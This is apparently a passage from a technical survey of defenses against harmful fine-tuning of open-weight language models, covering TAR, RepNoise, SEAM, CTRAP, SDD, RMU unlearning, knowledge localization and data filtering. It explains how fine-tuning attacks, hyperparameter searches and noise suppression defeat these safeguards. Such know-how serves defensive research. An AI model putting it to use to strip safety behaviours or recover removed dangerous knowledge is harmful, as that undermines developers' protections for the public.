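Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built an anchoring defense called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They start with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, simulate fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps on it, measure how well the safeguard survives, and adjust the original weights so that it survives better. Computing the exact adjustment would require tracing every weight's effect through the whole simulated attack, so they treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and apply the attacked model's gradient directly to the original weights. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions and internal activations on harmless text close to what they were.

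The measure of survival mattered a great deal. Training the model to maximize the attacker's loss made the loss rise sharply for the first few simulated steps and then drop again, so the attacker only had to keep training. For dangerous knowledge, maximizing entropy worked better. This means training the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over many possible next words, and it eventually obstructed the simulated attack from start to finish.

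The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the WMDP questions, averaged over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. Guessing gives 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method. The last two columns give accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack.

| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP, RMU after attack | WMDP, TAR after attack | MMLU, no defense | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
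| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR withstood attacks that almost completely defeated the earlier method, but it also made the model less capable for everyone who uses it. Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by 10.6 points on average, and the biology version lost about 30% of its margin over guessing.

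TAR protected refusal much less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation quality score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that protection varied when the attacker trained only a small add-on to the weights or used learning rates unlike those in the rehearsals.

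### Scrambling harmful representations

Rosati and colleagues' method, RepNoise, uses anchoring without rehearsal. They suspected that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representation of harmful material intact and merely routes around it, so that fine-tuning can easily restore the old route. RepNoise tries to destroy the representation by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

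The first term is the model's loss on harmless text, which preserves its general ability. The second measures how far its activations on harmful text are from random noise. The third is its loss on harmful answers, which training raises because of the minus sign. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. If the activations for a harmful text looked exactly like noise, they would carry no information about that text, so later layers could not use them to produce a harmful answer.

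On Llama 2 7B, six fine-tuning attacks raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With the RepNoise defense, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. General ability hardly changed (MMLU fell from 0.46 to 0.45), and the defended model learned several harmless writing tasks as well as the undefended one.

In a follow-up experiment, Rosati and colleagues installed the defense again with some layers frozen, so that it could change only the others. The defense worked nearly as well with the later layers (20 to 31) frozen, but it gave no protection with the first ten frozen, and harmfulness after the attacks reached 0.72 or 0.73. A simpler defense without the noise term changed mostly the last layers, and it failed against all but the weakest attack. A safeguard seems to be easy to remove when it sits late in the network, because the earlier layers still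 supply everything required for a harmful answer. Counting refusal pathways or listing safety neurons would not reveal this.

Rosati and colleagues describe serious limits to RepNoise. Higher learning rates and more data can defeat it, and it is sensitive to its settings. It withstood fine-tuning on types of harm left out of its training when they came from the same dataset, but fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different dataset could break it, and an attacker has no reason to use the developer's dataset.

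### Gradients that oppose each other

Self-destruction is a response to the worry that anchoring only slows the attacker down. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, note that under most existing defenses the gradient from harmful data still points toward a more harmful model, so an attacker who takes larger steps, or more of them, eventually succeeds. Their method, SEAM, is designed to make the same gradient point toward a model that is worse in general.

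A little calculus shows how. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of harmful loss and $g_c$ the gradient of capability loss. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce harmful loss changes capability loss to about

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta - \eta g_h) \approx \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) - \eta\, g_h \cdot g_c.$$

A gradient step that lowers harmful loss also improves general ability if the two gradients point in similar directions ($g_h \cdot g_c > 0$), and reduces it if they point in opposing directions ($g_h \cdot g_c < 0$). For example, if $g_h = (1, 0)$ and $g_c = (-0.6, 0.8)$, a step of size 0.1 lowers harmful loss by 0.1 and raises capability loss by 0.06.

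SEAM therefore includes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients in its training loss, to push them in opposite directions. Before release, it also trains the model to refuse and raises the model's loss on harmful data, so that an attack needs more training and does more damage to the model. When the researchers left out the cosine term, general ability mostly survived the attacks, so the self-destruction comes from the opposed gradients.

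In one test, they trained the defense on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the rest. The table shows harmfulness and average general ability, both in percent, for Llama 2 7B under attacks with increasing learning rates.

| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
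| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

When attacked, the undefended model became very harmful and lost almost no capability, while the defended model resisted moderate attacks and collapsed under strong ones. Harmless fine-tuning did not cause this collapse. Before any attack, the defended model wrongly refused 16% of borderline requests, compared with 24% for the original.

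### Trained collapse and irrelevant answers

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, turned to self-destruction after finding that anchoring failed. They fine-tuned two defended versions of Llama 2 7B on 500 harmful examples, one protected by RepNoise and the other by an unlearning method called NPO. Both resisted at first, but after about 400 steps they were as harmful as the undefended model. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which no selective defense removes. Even if a developer erases particular harmful knowledge, a model that learns quickly from examples will also learn quickly from harmful ones.

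CTRAP (short for "collapse trap") is designed to make harmful training destroy a model's general ability. During alignment, the developer simulates a single harmful training step and trains the model to respond to ordinary conversation after that step by repeating the word "error". The released model doesn't do this, but its weights are close to values that would make it do so, and harmful training is meant to move them there.

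Fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on 500 harmful examples produced harmful responses 65.5% of the time without the CTRAP defense and 11.3% of the time with it. CTRAP had little effect on accuracy after harmless fine-tuning. However, the harmful response rate with CTRAP rose with the number of harmful examples, from 2.5% at 300 to 7.2% at 400 and 11.3% at 500, the largest number tested.

The simplest of the three methods changes only the training data. *SDD* (Chen, Lu et al., 2025) paired harmful requests with fluent answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with cyberbullying might be paired with a short biography of a novelist. Chen and colleagues checked that no answer happened to be relevant, then fine-tuned the model on the pairs. An attacker who later trains the model toward harmful answers has to make the unrelated answers less likely. Since those answers are well written,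 Chen and colleagues expected the attack to damage the model's writing in general.

Harmful fine-tuning cut the MMLU score of a defended Llama 2 7B chat model from 47.0 to 29.3 and its score on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.0 to 13.8. Harmless fine-tuning slightly raised both scores. After both models were trained on 100 harmful examples, 80% of the original model's responses received the highest harm rating, while none of the defended model's did.

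The theory behind SDD is weaker than the experimental results. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, harmful fine-tuning reduces general ability under certain conditions. They don't prove that their training data create those conditions, or that an attacker can't avoid them. For example, making the model less likely to answer a question about bullying with a biography doesn't necessarily make it worse at writing biographies on request.

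### Self-destruction as trained entanglement

Self-destruction is meant to give a model the same protection that entanglement gave the toy network, where deleting component A ruined the model. The parts that produce refusal may have nothing to do with mathematics or grammar, but training that weakens refusal is supposed to damage those abilities too. The developer deliberately creates this entanglement in how the weights respond to training.

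By default, a model doesn't lose much ability when someone trains away its safety. When Wang and colleagues plotted gradients from harmful and harmless data in an undefended Llama 2 7B, the two kinds overlapped heavily once the researchers set aside the main difference between them. Ponkshe and colleagues similarly found that harmful and useful training change a model along many of the same directions. An attacker who trains an ordinary model on harmful data is therefore doing something close to ordinary training, which is presumably why the model loses so little ability.

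Trained entanglement also protects against fewer kinds of tampering than natural entanglement does. Opposed gradients hinder attackers who use gradient-based training, but a model can be altered in other ways. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that defenses built against fine-tuning, including TAR and SEAM, can fail against interventions that require no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise treats resistance to fine-tuning as only part of tamper resistance.

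The coupling protects against training only if attackers can't find a way to make the model harmful without setting off the collapse. Wei and colleagues got past the natural entanglement of refusal in Llama 2 by pruning around the shared weights. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood several attacks that tried to avoid the collapse, but they leave open whether it would survive one optimized for a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

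### Four pictures of the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues also found that the training objectives of the fifteen defenses follow four templates. Each template adds to an ordinary alignment loss and is based on an assumption about what the attacker will do.

In the first template, the developer makes the safeguard hold under any change to the weights or activations up to a certain size. Several defenses, such as Vaccine, do this on the assumption that the attacker won't change the model more than that. The second template removes information from the model's representations of harmful text, as RepNoise does, so it covers the representations that exist when the developer applies it. The third simulates an attack and trains on the outcome. The fourth makes learning harmful behavior damage the model generally, without simulating an attack. SEAM does this through gradients and SDD through data.

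The third template shows how close the two strategies are mathematically:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights the developer will release, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. SimAttack is a short simulated attack that uses the developer's own harmful examples $D_h$, and $\theta'$ denotes the weights after the attack. The penalty $R$ is high when the attacked model lacks a property the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In anchoring defenses such as TAR, the property is that the attacked model still refuses harmful requests, while in self-destruction defenses such as CTRAP, it is that the attacked model no longer works.

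In each of the four pictures, the attacker moves the weights only a limited distance, trains for a limited number of steps, or uses data like the developer's. After release, nothing forces a real attacker to stay within these limits.

### Training for longer

Soon after these defenses appeared, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of them, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, changing the random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or dataset could overturn the original conclusions. Qi, Wei and colleagues granted that such defenses might one day raise attackers' costs, but warned against relying on them too heavily in their current state.

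Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker changes only the length of training. They built six defenses covering both strategies and every template except the second. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning train the safeguard to hold under small disturbances. Booster simulates one harmful step and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. CTRAP and SDD are self-destruction defenses. They applied all six to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B, and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. For comparison, they attacked the undefended models in the same way.

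Each run trained on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 updates. At 21 points during training, the researchers measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request.

In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range from 0.022 to 0.520. The average is more informative than the fact that every run showed a rise, because a rise of 0.022 would hardly matter. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so by then it made almost no difference which defense the developer had chosen, or whether there was one.

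Some of these attacks don't reduce the model's general ability. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama 2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its general ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537.

The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defense had already lowered the model's general ability to 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and ability ended at 0.378 under the strongest attack. In other runs, the attack itself caused some of the loss of ability that self-destruction is supposed to cause. VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while its ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about what random guessing among four choices would score. CTRAP on Zephyr rose in harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 and lost only about an eighth of its ability,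 from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss an attacker would probably accept.

The test did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM, so it did not check the best evidence for self-destruction, which comes from SEAM. Each run used one random seed, all runs used the same dataset, and the researchers had to adapt SAM-unlearning from a different task. Some of these choices may have weakened a defense. But the attack was also deliberately simple. It used no knowledge of how any defense worked, and a real attacker could do better.

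### Searching for the best attack

TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues that found all 21 of its models vulnerable, used an automated search to choose the attack settings, with 40 trials for every pairing of attack and model, whereas Zloczower and colleagues fixed the attack and extended it. TamperBench caps the ability a model can lose at a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. This makes it a fair test of self-destruction, because a collapsed model doesn't count as a success for the attacker. Although MMLU-Pro is only one test of ability, when scores on it fell by a tenth or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually did too (in 79 to 89% of cases).

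Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses, including SDD, and applied each to three models with 8 billion weights. On Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, the SDD models' average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended models', so the search had turned up attacks that made them harmful without the collapse SDD is meant to cause. Booster did no better. Two other defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 before any attack, and harmfulness after attacks was still 0.70 or more.

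TAR showed the most promise. The official TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

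These results are hard to reconcile with the original papers unless the defenses are narrow. A developer tunes a defense against certain attacks, and it works well against those and similar ones, but a search over settings finds other attacks that it doesn't stop.

### Moving second

The developer commits to a defense first, and the attacker then chooses the data, settings and length of training. Zloczower and colleagues argue that this order is the underlying problem, and that a developer can't solve it by training for longer, because the attacker can always choose a longer attack than the defense assumes.

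Preparing for a longer attack also takes much more computation than running one. Suppose a developer simulates a 64-step attack at each of 750 updates, the figures used in TAR's experiments on dangerous knowledge. Without shortcuts, that takes 48,000 simulated steps. Preparing for attacks twice as long would take another 48,000, while an attacker would need only 64 more steps to match it. TAR's protection did extend beyond the attacks it simulated, since most of its tests used attacks of 500 steps. But an attacker can run ten times as many steps with little extra effort. Zloczower and colleagues cite a guideline from research on adversarial examples that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

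The developer also needs the defense to hold against everyone who downloads the model. Even if most attackers fail, one who succeeds can publish the altered weights, and the others can then use them without paying to retrain the model themselves.

A developer could reasonably ask only so much of such a defense. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who can spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. If removing refusal cost that much, open weights would give an attacker no shortcut. A few thousand updates on a small model cost far less.

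### What a delay is worth

A defense that only delays attackers still stops people who do not try very hard, and it may prevent accidents. Hossain and colleagues tested this by weakening one of their attacks to at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples in the data, and tuning two defenses against it. One defense, Booster, reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. The other, a variant of TAR, reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defense, tuned or not.

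As with freezing, a delay helps most where a host controls the training. Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for such hosts, which can limit the learning rate and the size of a customer's dataset. A safeguard that withstands 500 harmful examples could be quite useful there, alongside data screening. In a downloaded model, the same safeguard lasts only until someone collects more examples.

For open weights, slowing the removal of safety behaviors gains time and deters attackers who lack money or skill. It may not gain much time, though. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended models. Skill may also become a weaker barrier. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that once an attacker has a model that can do the necessary engineering,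 tamper resistance mostly just raises the attacker's costs.

Fine-tuning away a model's safety behaviors takes little effort, partly because the attacker doesn't have to teach the model much. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, probes detected harmful requests no better after a harmful fine-tuning attack than before it, so the attack apparently only used what the model already contained. An attacker would have to do more work if the model lacked the dangerous knowledge and they had to supply it.

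## Cutting dangerous knowledge out of a finished model

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge and keeps the rest. It would be easy if dangerous knowledge were bottlenecked, because the developer could delete one component and keep the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

Ordinary training does not favor that layout. Text on any subject can change any weight, and training rewards only better predictions. A model predicts virology papers better if it reuses what it has already learned about cells, genes and proteins, so dangerous knowledge shares weights with the harmless knowledge it builds on. The developer of a finished model has to either find the weights that hold the dangerous knowledge or train the model until that knowledge no longer appears in its outputs.

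### RMU, step by step

The standard unlearning method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test. It needs a *forget set* of text covering the knowledge to remove and a *retain set* covering the knowledge to keep. The forget set consists of biology papers and software documents on the topics in WMDP, and the retain set is ordinary encyclopedia text. Li and colleagues also built retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but unrelated text worked better, since text close to the forget set could teach the model the removed material again.

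The developer picks a layer $\ell$, draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ once, and multiplies it by a large constant $c$. A copy of the model then trains to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\lVert M'_\ell(x_f) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\lVert M'_\ell(x_r) - M_\ell(x_r)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $M_\ell(x)$ and $M'_\ell(x)$ are the activations that text $x$ produces at layer $\ell$ in the original model and in the copy. The first term is small when every dangerous text $x_f$ produces the same meaningless vector. The second is small when harmless texts $x_r$ produce the activations they always did, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it change. On dangerous text, the later layers receive noise and the model writes gibberish.

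The first version of the method, CUT, used a direction computed from the difference between prompts describing a novice and an expert. RMU replaced this with a random direction. CUT lowered the WMDP biology score of Zephyr 7B from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, the level of guessing. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The larger Yi 34B lost more general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 72.9% to 69.0%. Scores also fell on 122 unpublished biology questions that Li and colleagues had judged too sensitive for the public test.

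The cut was imprecise. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but it did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such damage to RMU disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap in them. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set in a harmless question can make models of this kind misbehave.

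### Noise over intact knowledge

RMU's objective only requires activations at one layer to look like noise. It does not refer to the weights that hold the knowledge, and in a 32-layer model, 29 layers keep their original weights.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, compared Zephyr 7B before and after RMU. On dangerous prompts, the altered model's activations jumped in size at the targeted layer, resembling injected noise. When the researchers suppressed this noise, the model wrote coherent answers again. It also regained about 71% of its lost WMDP performance in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity.

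The rest of the loss seems harder to undo. The note's explanation is that RMU turned some neurons that used to help with dangerous questions into sources of noise. That would have destroyed their old function, but preliminary tests of this explanation were inconclusive. The work took only a few days and covered one model, but it suggests that RMU mostly left the knowledge in place and added a safeguard, and that the safeguard was bottlenecked. Someone with the weights could disable it much as they could disable refusal.

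The note also casts doubt on some earlier evidence of erasure. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from an unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which suggested that the method had not just hidden the information. But a classifier can also fail because noise in the activations obscures knowledge that the model still has. Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak search, which extracted nothing from the unlearned Yi 34B in 2,500 steps but succeeded on the original in fewer than 50. However, they tested only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. In a comment on the note, one of RMU's developers was unsure whether the method should still count as unlearning. Fine-tuning attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues restored most of the biology score that an RMU model had lost, which also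 suggests that the knowledge had not been erased.

Newer methods score better on the usual tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B, though RMU is still the only method it compares against on larger models. Those tests measure what a model answers, so they can't show whether a method removes more of the knowledge or just hides it better.

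### Locating a fact and editing it

A natural remedy is to find the weights that hold the knowledge and change only those. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding them helps, using 652 simple facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had learned.

They located each fact by *causal tracing*. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the undisturbed activations a few layers at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back:

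$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

The probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.47, their tracing effect would be about 0.5.

Next, Hase and colleagues replaced each fact with a false one by editing a single feed-forward layer, and repeated this at nine layers. Edits generally worked no better at the layers where tracing located the fact, although they should have worked best there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (-0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to erase a fact by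 lowering the probability of the right answer.

The edits succeeded, with average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This helps someone correct an error, because one edit at nearly any layer can override the old answer, but someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge has to deal with every place that holds it. The study's erasure test checked only whether the model still gave the answer, and a model can pass that test with the knowledge intact.

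### Fact lookup and read-out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that where a developer edits the model does matter, and that methods like causal tracing tend to find the wrong place. When a model completes a sentence about an athlete, early feed-forward layers add information about the sport to the activations for the athlete's name, a step called *fact lookup*. Later components then read out the sport and turn it into an answer. A method that ranks components by their effect on the answer tends to favor these later ones. If the developer changes only those, the model still looks up the sport, and other components may use that information to answer a differently worded question.

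Guo and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using 1,567 athletes in three sports and a separate set of general facts. To find the lookup stage for the athletes, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations. The probes improved rapidly from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so the researchers trained only the feed-forward layers in that range.

In one task, the models had to forget which sport each basketball player plays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterward, so lower numbers are better in the two basketball columns. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

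| Weights trained | Basketball players, usual wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

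When attribution patching was used to choose which components to train, the model seemed to have forgotten the facts completely, but it still picked the right sport 77% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model worked far better than training only the components that either tracing method chose, so training the wrong components can be worse than training all of them.

A model could do well on this task just by avoiding the word "basketball". A harder task removes that shortcut by assigning a wrong sport to 16 or 64 individual athletes. The lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer more often than the other edits did, by more than 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of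 the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

Probe results support the same explanation. A probe could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by the tracing methods, but it was much less accurate after lookup edits.

The advantage over unguided training is less clear. In the appendix, training the whole model or a random selection of components was competitive with lookup edits at resisting relearning. On the general facts, no model relearned more than 7%, whichever components the researchers trained, so that test was too weak to separate the methods. The best evidence for choosing the lookup stage is therefore that edits there resist rewording.

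The results for athletes also may not carry over to virology. The probes worked because every athlete belonged to one of three sports, and the general facts already required a different, partly manual analysis. Dangerous expertise includes procedures and judgment as well as facts, and the study did not test whether those have a lookup stage.

### Knowledge planted in known weights

None of these experiments has an independent record of where the model stores the knowledge. Checking one localization method against another shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the model would store the facts before it learned them.

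They continued training two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. They then tried to make the models forget details about three groups and keep details about the other three.

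Boglioni and colleagues measured precision by scoring how much unlearning had changed each weight, then computing the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups would score higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A perfect method would get 1, and one that ignored location would get 0.5.

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits layers that earlier tracing work had identified, MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model, and SimNPO trains the model to make the forgotten answers unlikely. For comparison, they also tested OracleGrad, a very simple method that was given the true list of weights. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

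| Method | Text still matched, details to forget (%) | Text still matched, details to keep (%) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

The three existing methods had a precision between 0.500 and 0.516 for both models and all four kinds of detail. SimNPO suppressed answers well, but it changed weights almost regardless of where the knowledge was. In the larger model, this lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points. With OracleGrad, the score never fell by more than 1.5 points.

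Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether forgotten details would resurface. They fine-tuned the models on questions about people outside both sets, then asked for each forgotten detail up to 200 times. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. But SimNPO protected phone and driver's license numbers as well as OracleGrad did. Precise removal spared the rest of the model, but it wasn't always needed to resist this attack.

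Existing methods may also do better on natural knowledge than these near-chance scores suggest. The planted weights were scattered at random through the network, and a classifier trained to tell them from other weights barely beat guessing. AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit whole layers or modules, so they could not have matched this pattern exactly. However, their precision was no better when the researchers measured it only within the parts each method could edit. Natural knowledge may be stored in a more orderly way, or it may have no compact location.

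### Self-repair

Removing the right component can also have less effect than expected, because later components partly make up for the loss. This is called *self-repair*, or the Hydra effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated each attention and feed-forward layer in turn by replacing its output with what it had produced on other prompts.

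In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute much more to the answer than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the loss. If a layer normally added 2.0 to the answer's score, ablating it would therefore lower the score by only about 0.6. The later layers compensate within a single pass through the network, without retraining.

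Researchers had earlier found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, and suggested that dropout (randomly silencing parts of the network during training) caused them. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout. They speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that tolerate such losses, but they did not test this.

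Self-repair weakens each cut a developer makes and also makes it harder to find the next component to remove. In the example above, a ranking based on ablation would record 0.6 for a layer that contributes 2.0, so the components with the best backups would look the least important. Once the developer removes a component, its backup matters more, and the old ranking is out of date. Unlearning by further training partly avoids this if the training is scored on the model's final answers, which already include the effects of any repair. But it then has the earlier problem that training can suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

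The experiment concerned facts and not refusal, but it gives some support to the functional compensation that Li, Su and colleagues proposed to explain why searches for safety regions disagree. Removing one direction usually disables refusal, which suggests less self-repair for refusal than for facts. But the two kinds of ablation aren't equivalent, because erasing a direction at every layer also erases anything later layers would restore, whereas McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and left the others able to compensate. They also studied only short factual prompts in one model, so we don't know how strongly self-repair protects a large body of technical knowledge.

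### Where unlearning after training is useful

Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for hosted models. The host can apply it as the last step before serving the model, even after a customer's fine-tuning, and users can't access the activations to remove the noise it creates there. A jailbreak that gets past refusal still has to get past this noise, so hiding the knowledge may be enough for hosted models. The host can also keep the original model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, which limits the harm if RMU suppresses useful knowledge too.

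Anyone who downloads the weights can try to extract hidden knowledge from them directly. A developer who releases the weights therefore needs the knowledge to be gone, and a low WMDP score is poor evidence of that. Rewording the questions, probing early layers and retraining on part of the forgotten material are better checks, though passing them doesn't prove that nothing remains.

Better localization could still make it easier to remove knowledge from a finished model. OracleGrad used a crude method, raising the loss on what the model should forget and lowering it on what the model should keep, and it did well because it had a list of the weights to change. Existing tools can't produce such a list for a finished model, and Boglioni and colleagues doubt that ordinary models always store knowledge in compact sets of weights. They suggest that it may be better to confine what a model learns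 from sensitive data to chosen weights from the start of training.

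## Training dangerous knowledge into removable parts

A developer can deliberately bottleneck dangerous knowledge by choosing before training which weights will store it, which avoids having to search for it afterward. The developer lets text on the dangerous subject change only those weights, then deletes them before release, a step known as *excision*.

A simpler alternative is to leave the dangerous text out of training. A model that never saw the text can't hold hidden knowledge of it. Researchers therefore judge excision by how closely the resulting model resembles one trained on filtered data.

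### Leaving the text out

Language models train on hundreds of billions of tokens, so a filter has to use little computation per document. O'Brien and colleagues first checked each document against a list of keywords. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. The stronger version of the filter discarded the rest. In the weaker version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and those it classified as harmless were put back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation spent on training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

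In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) chose to remove too much rather than too little. They report that their classifier catches 98% of the dangerous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous.

One problem with document filters is that they are coarse. An article about indoor farming may contain one sentence on pathogens, and the filter must keep or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. In one version, the model reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The other version also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them.

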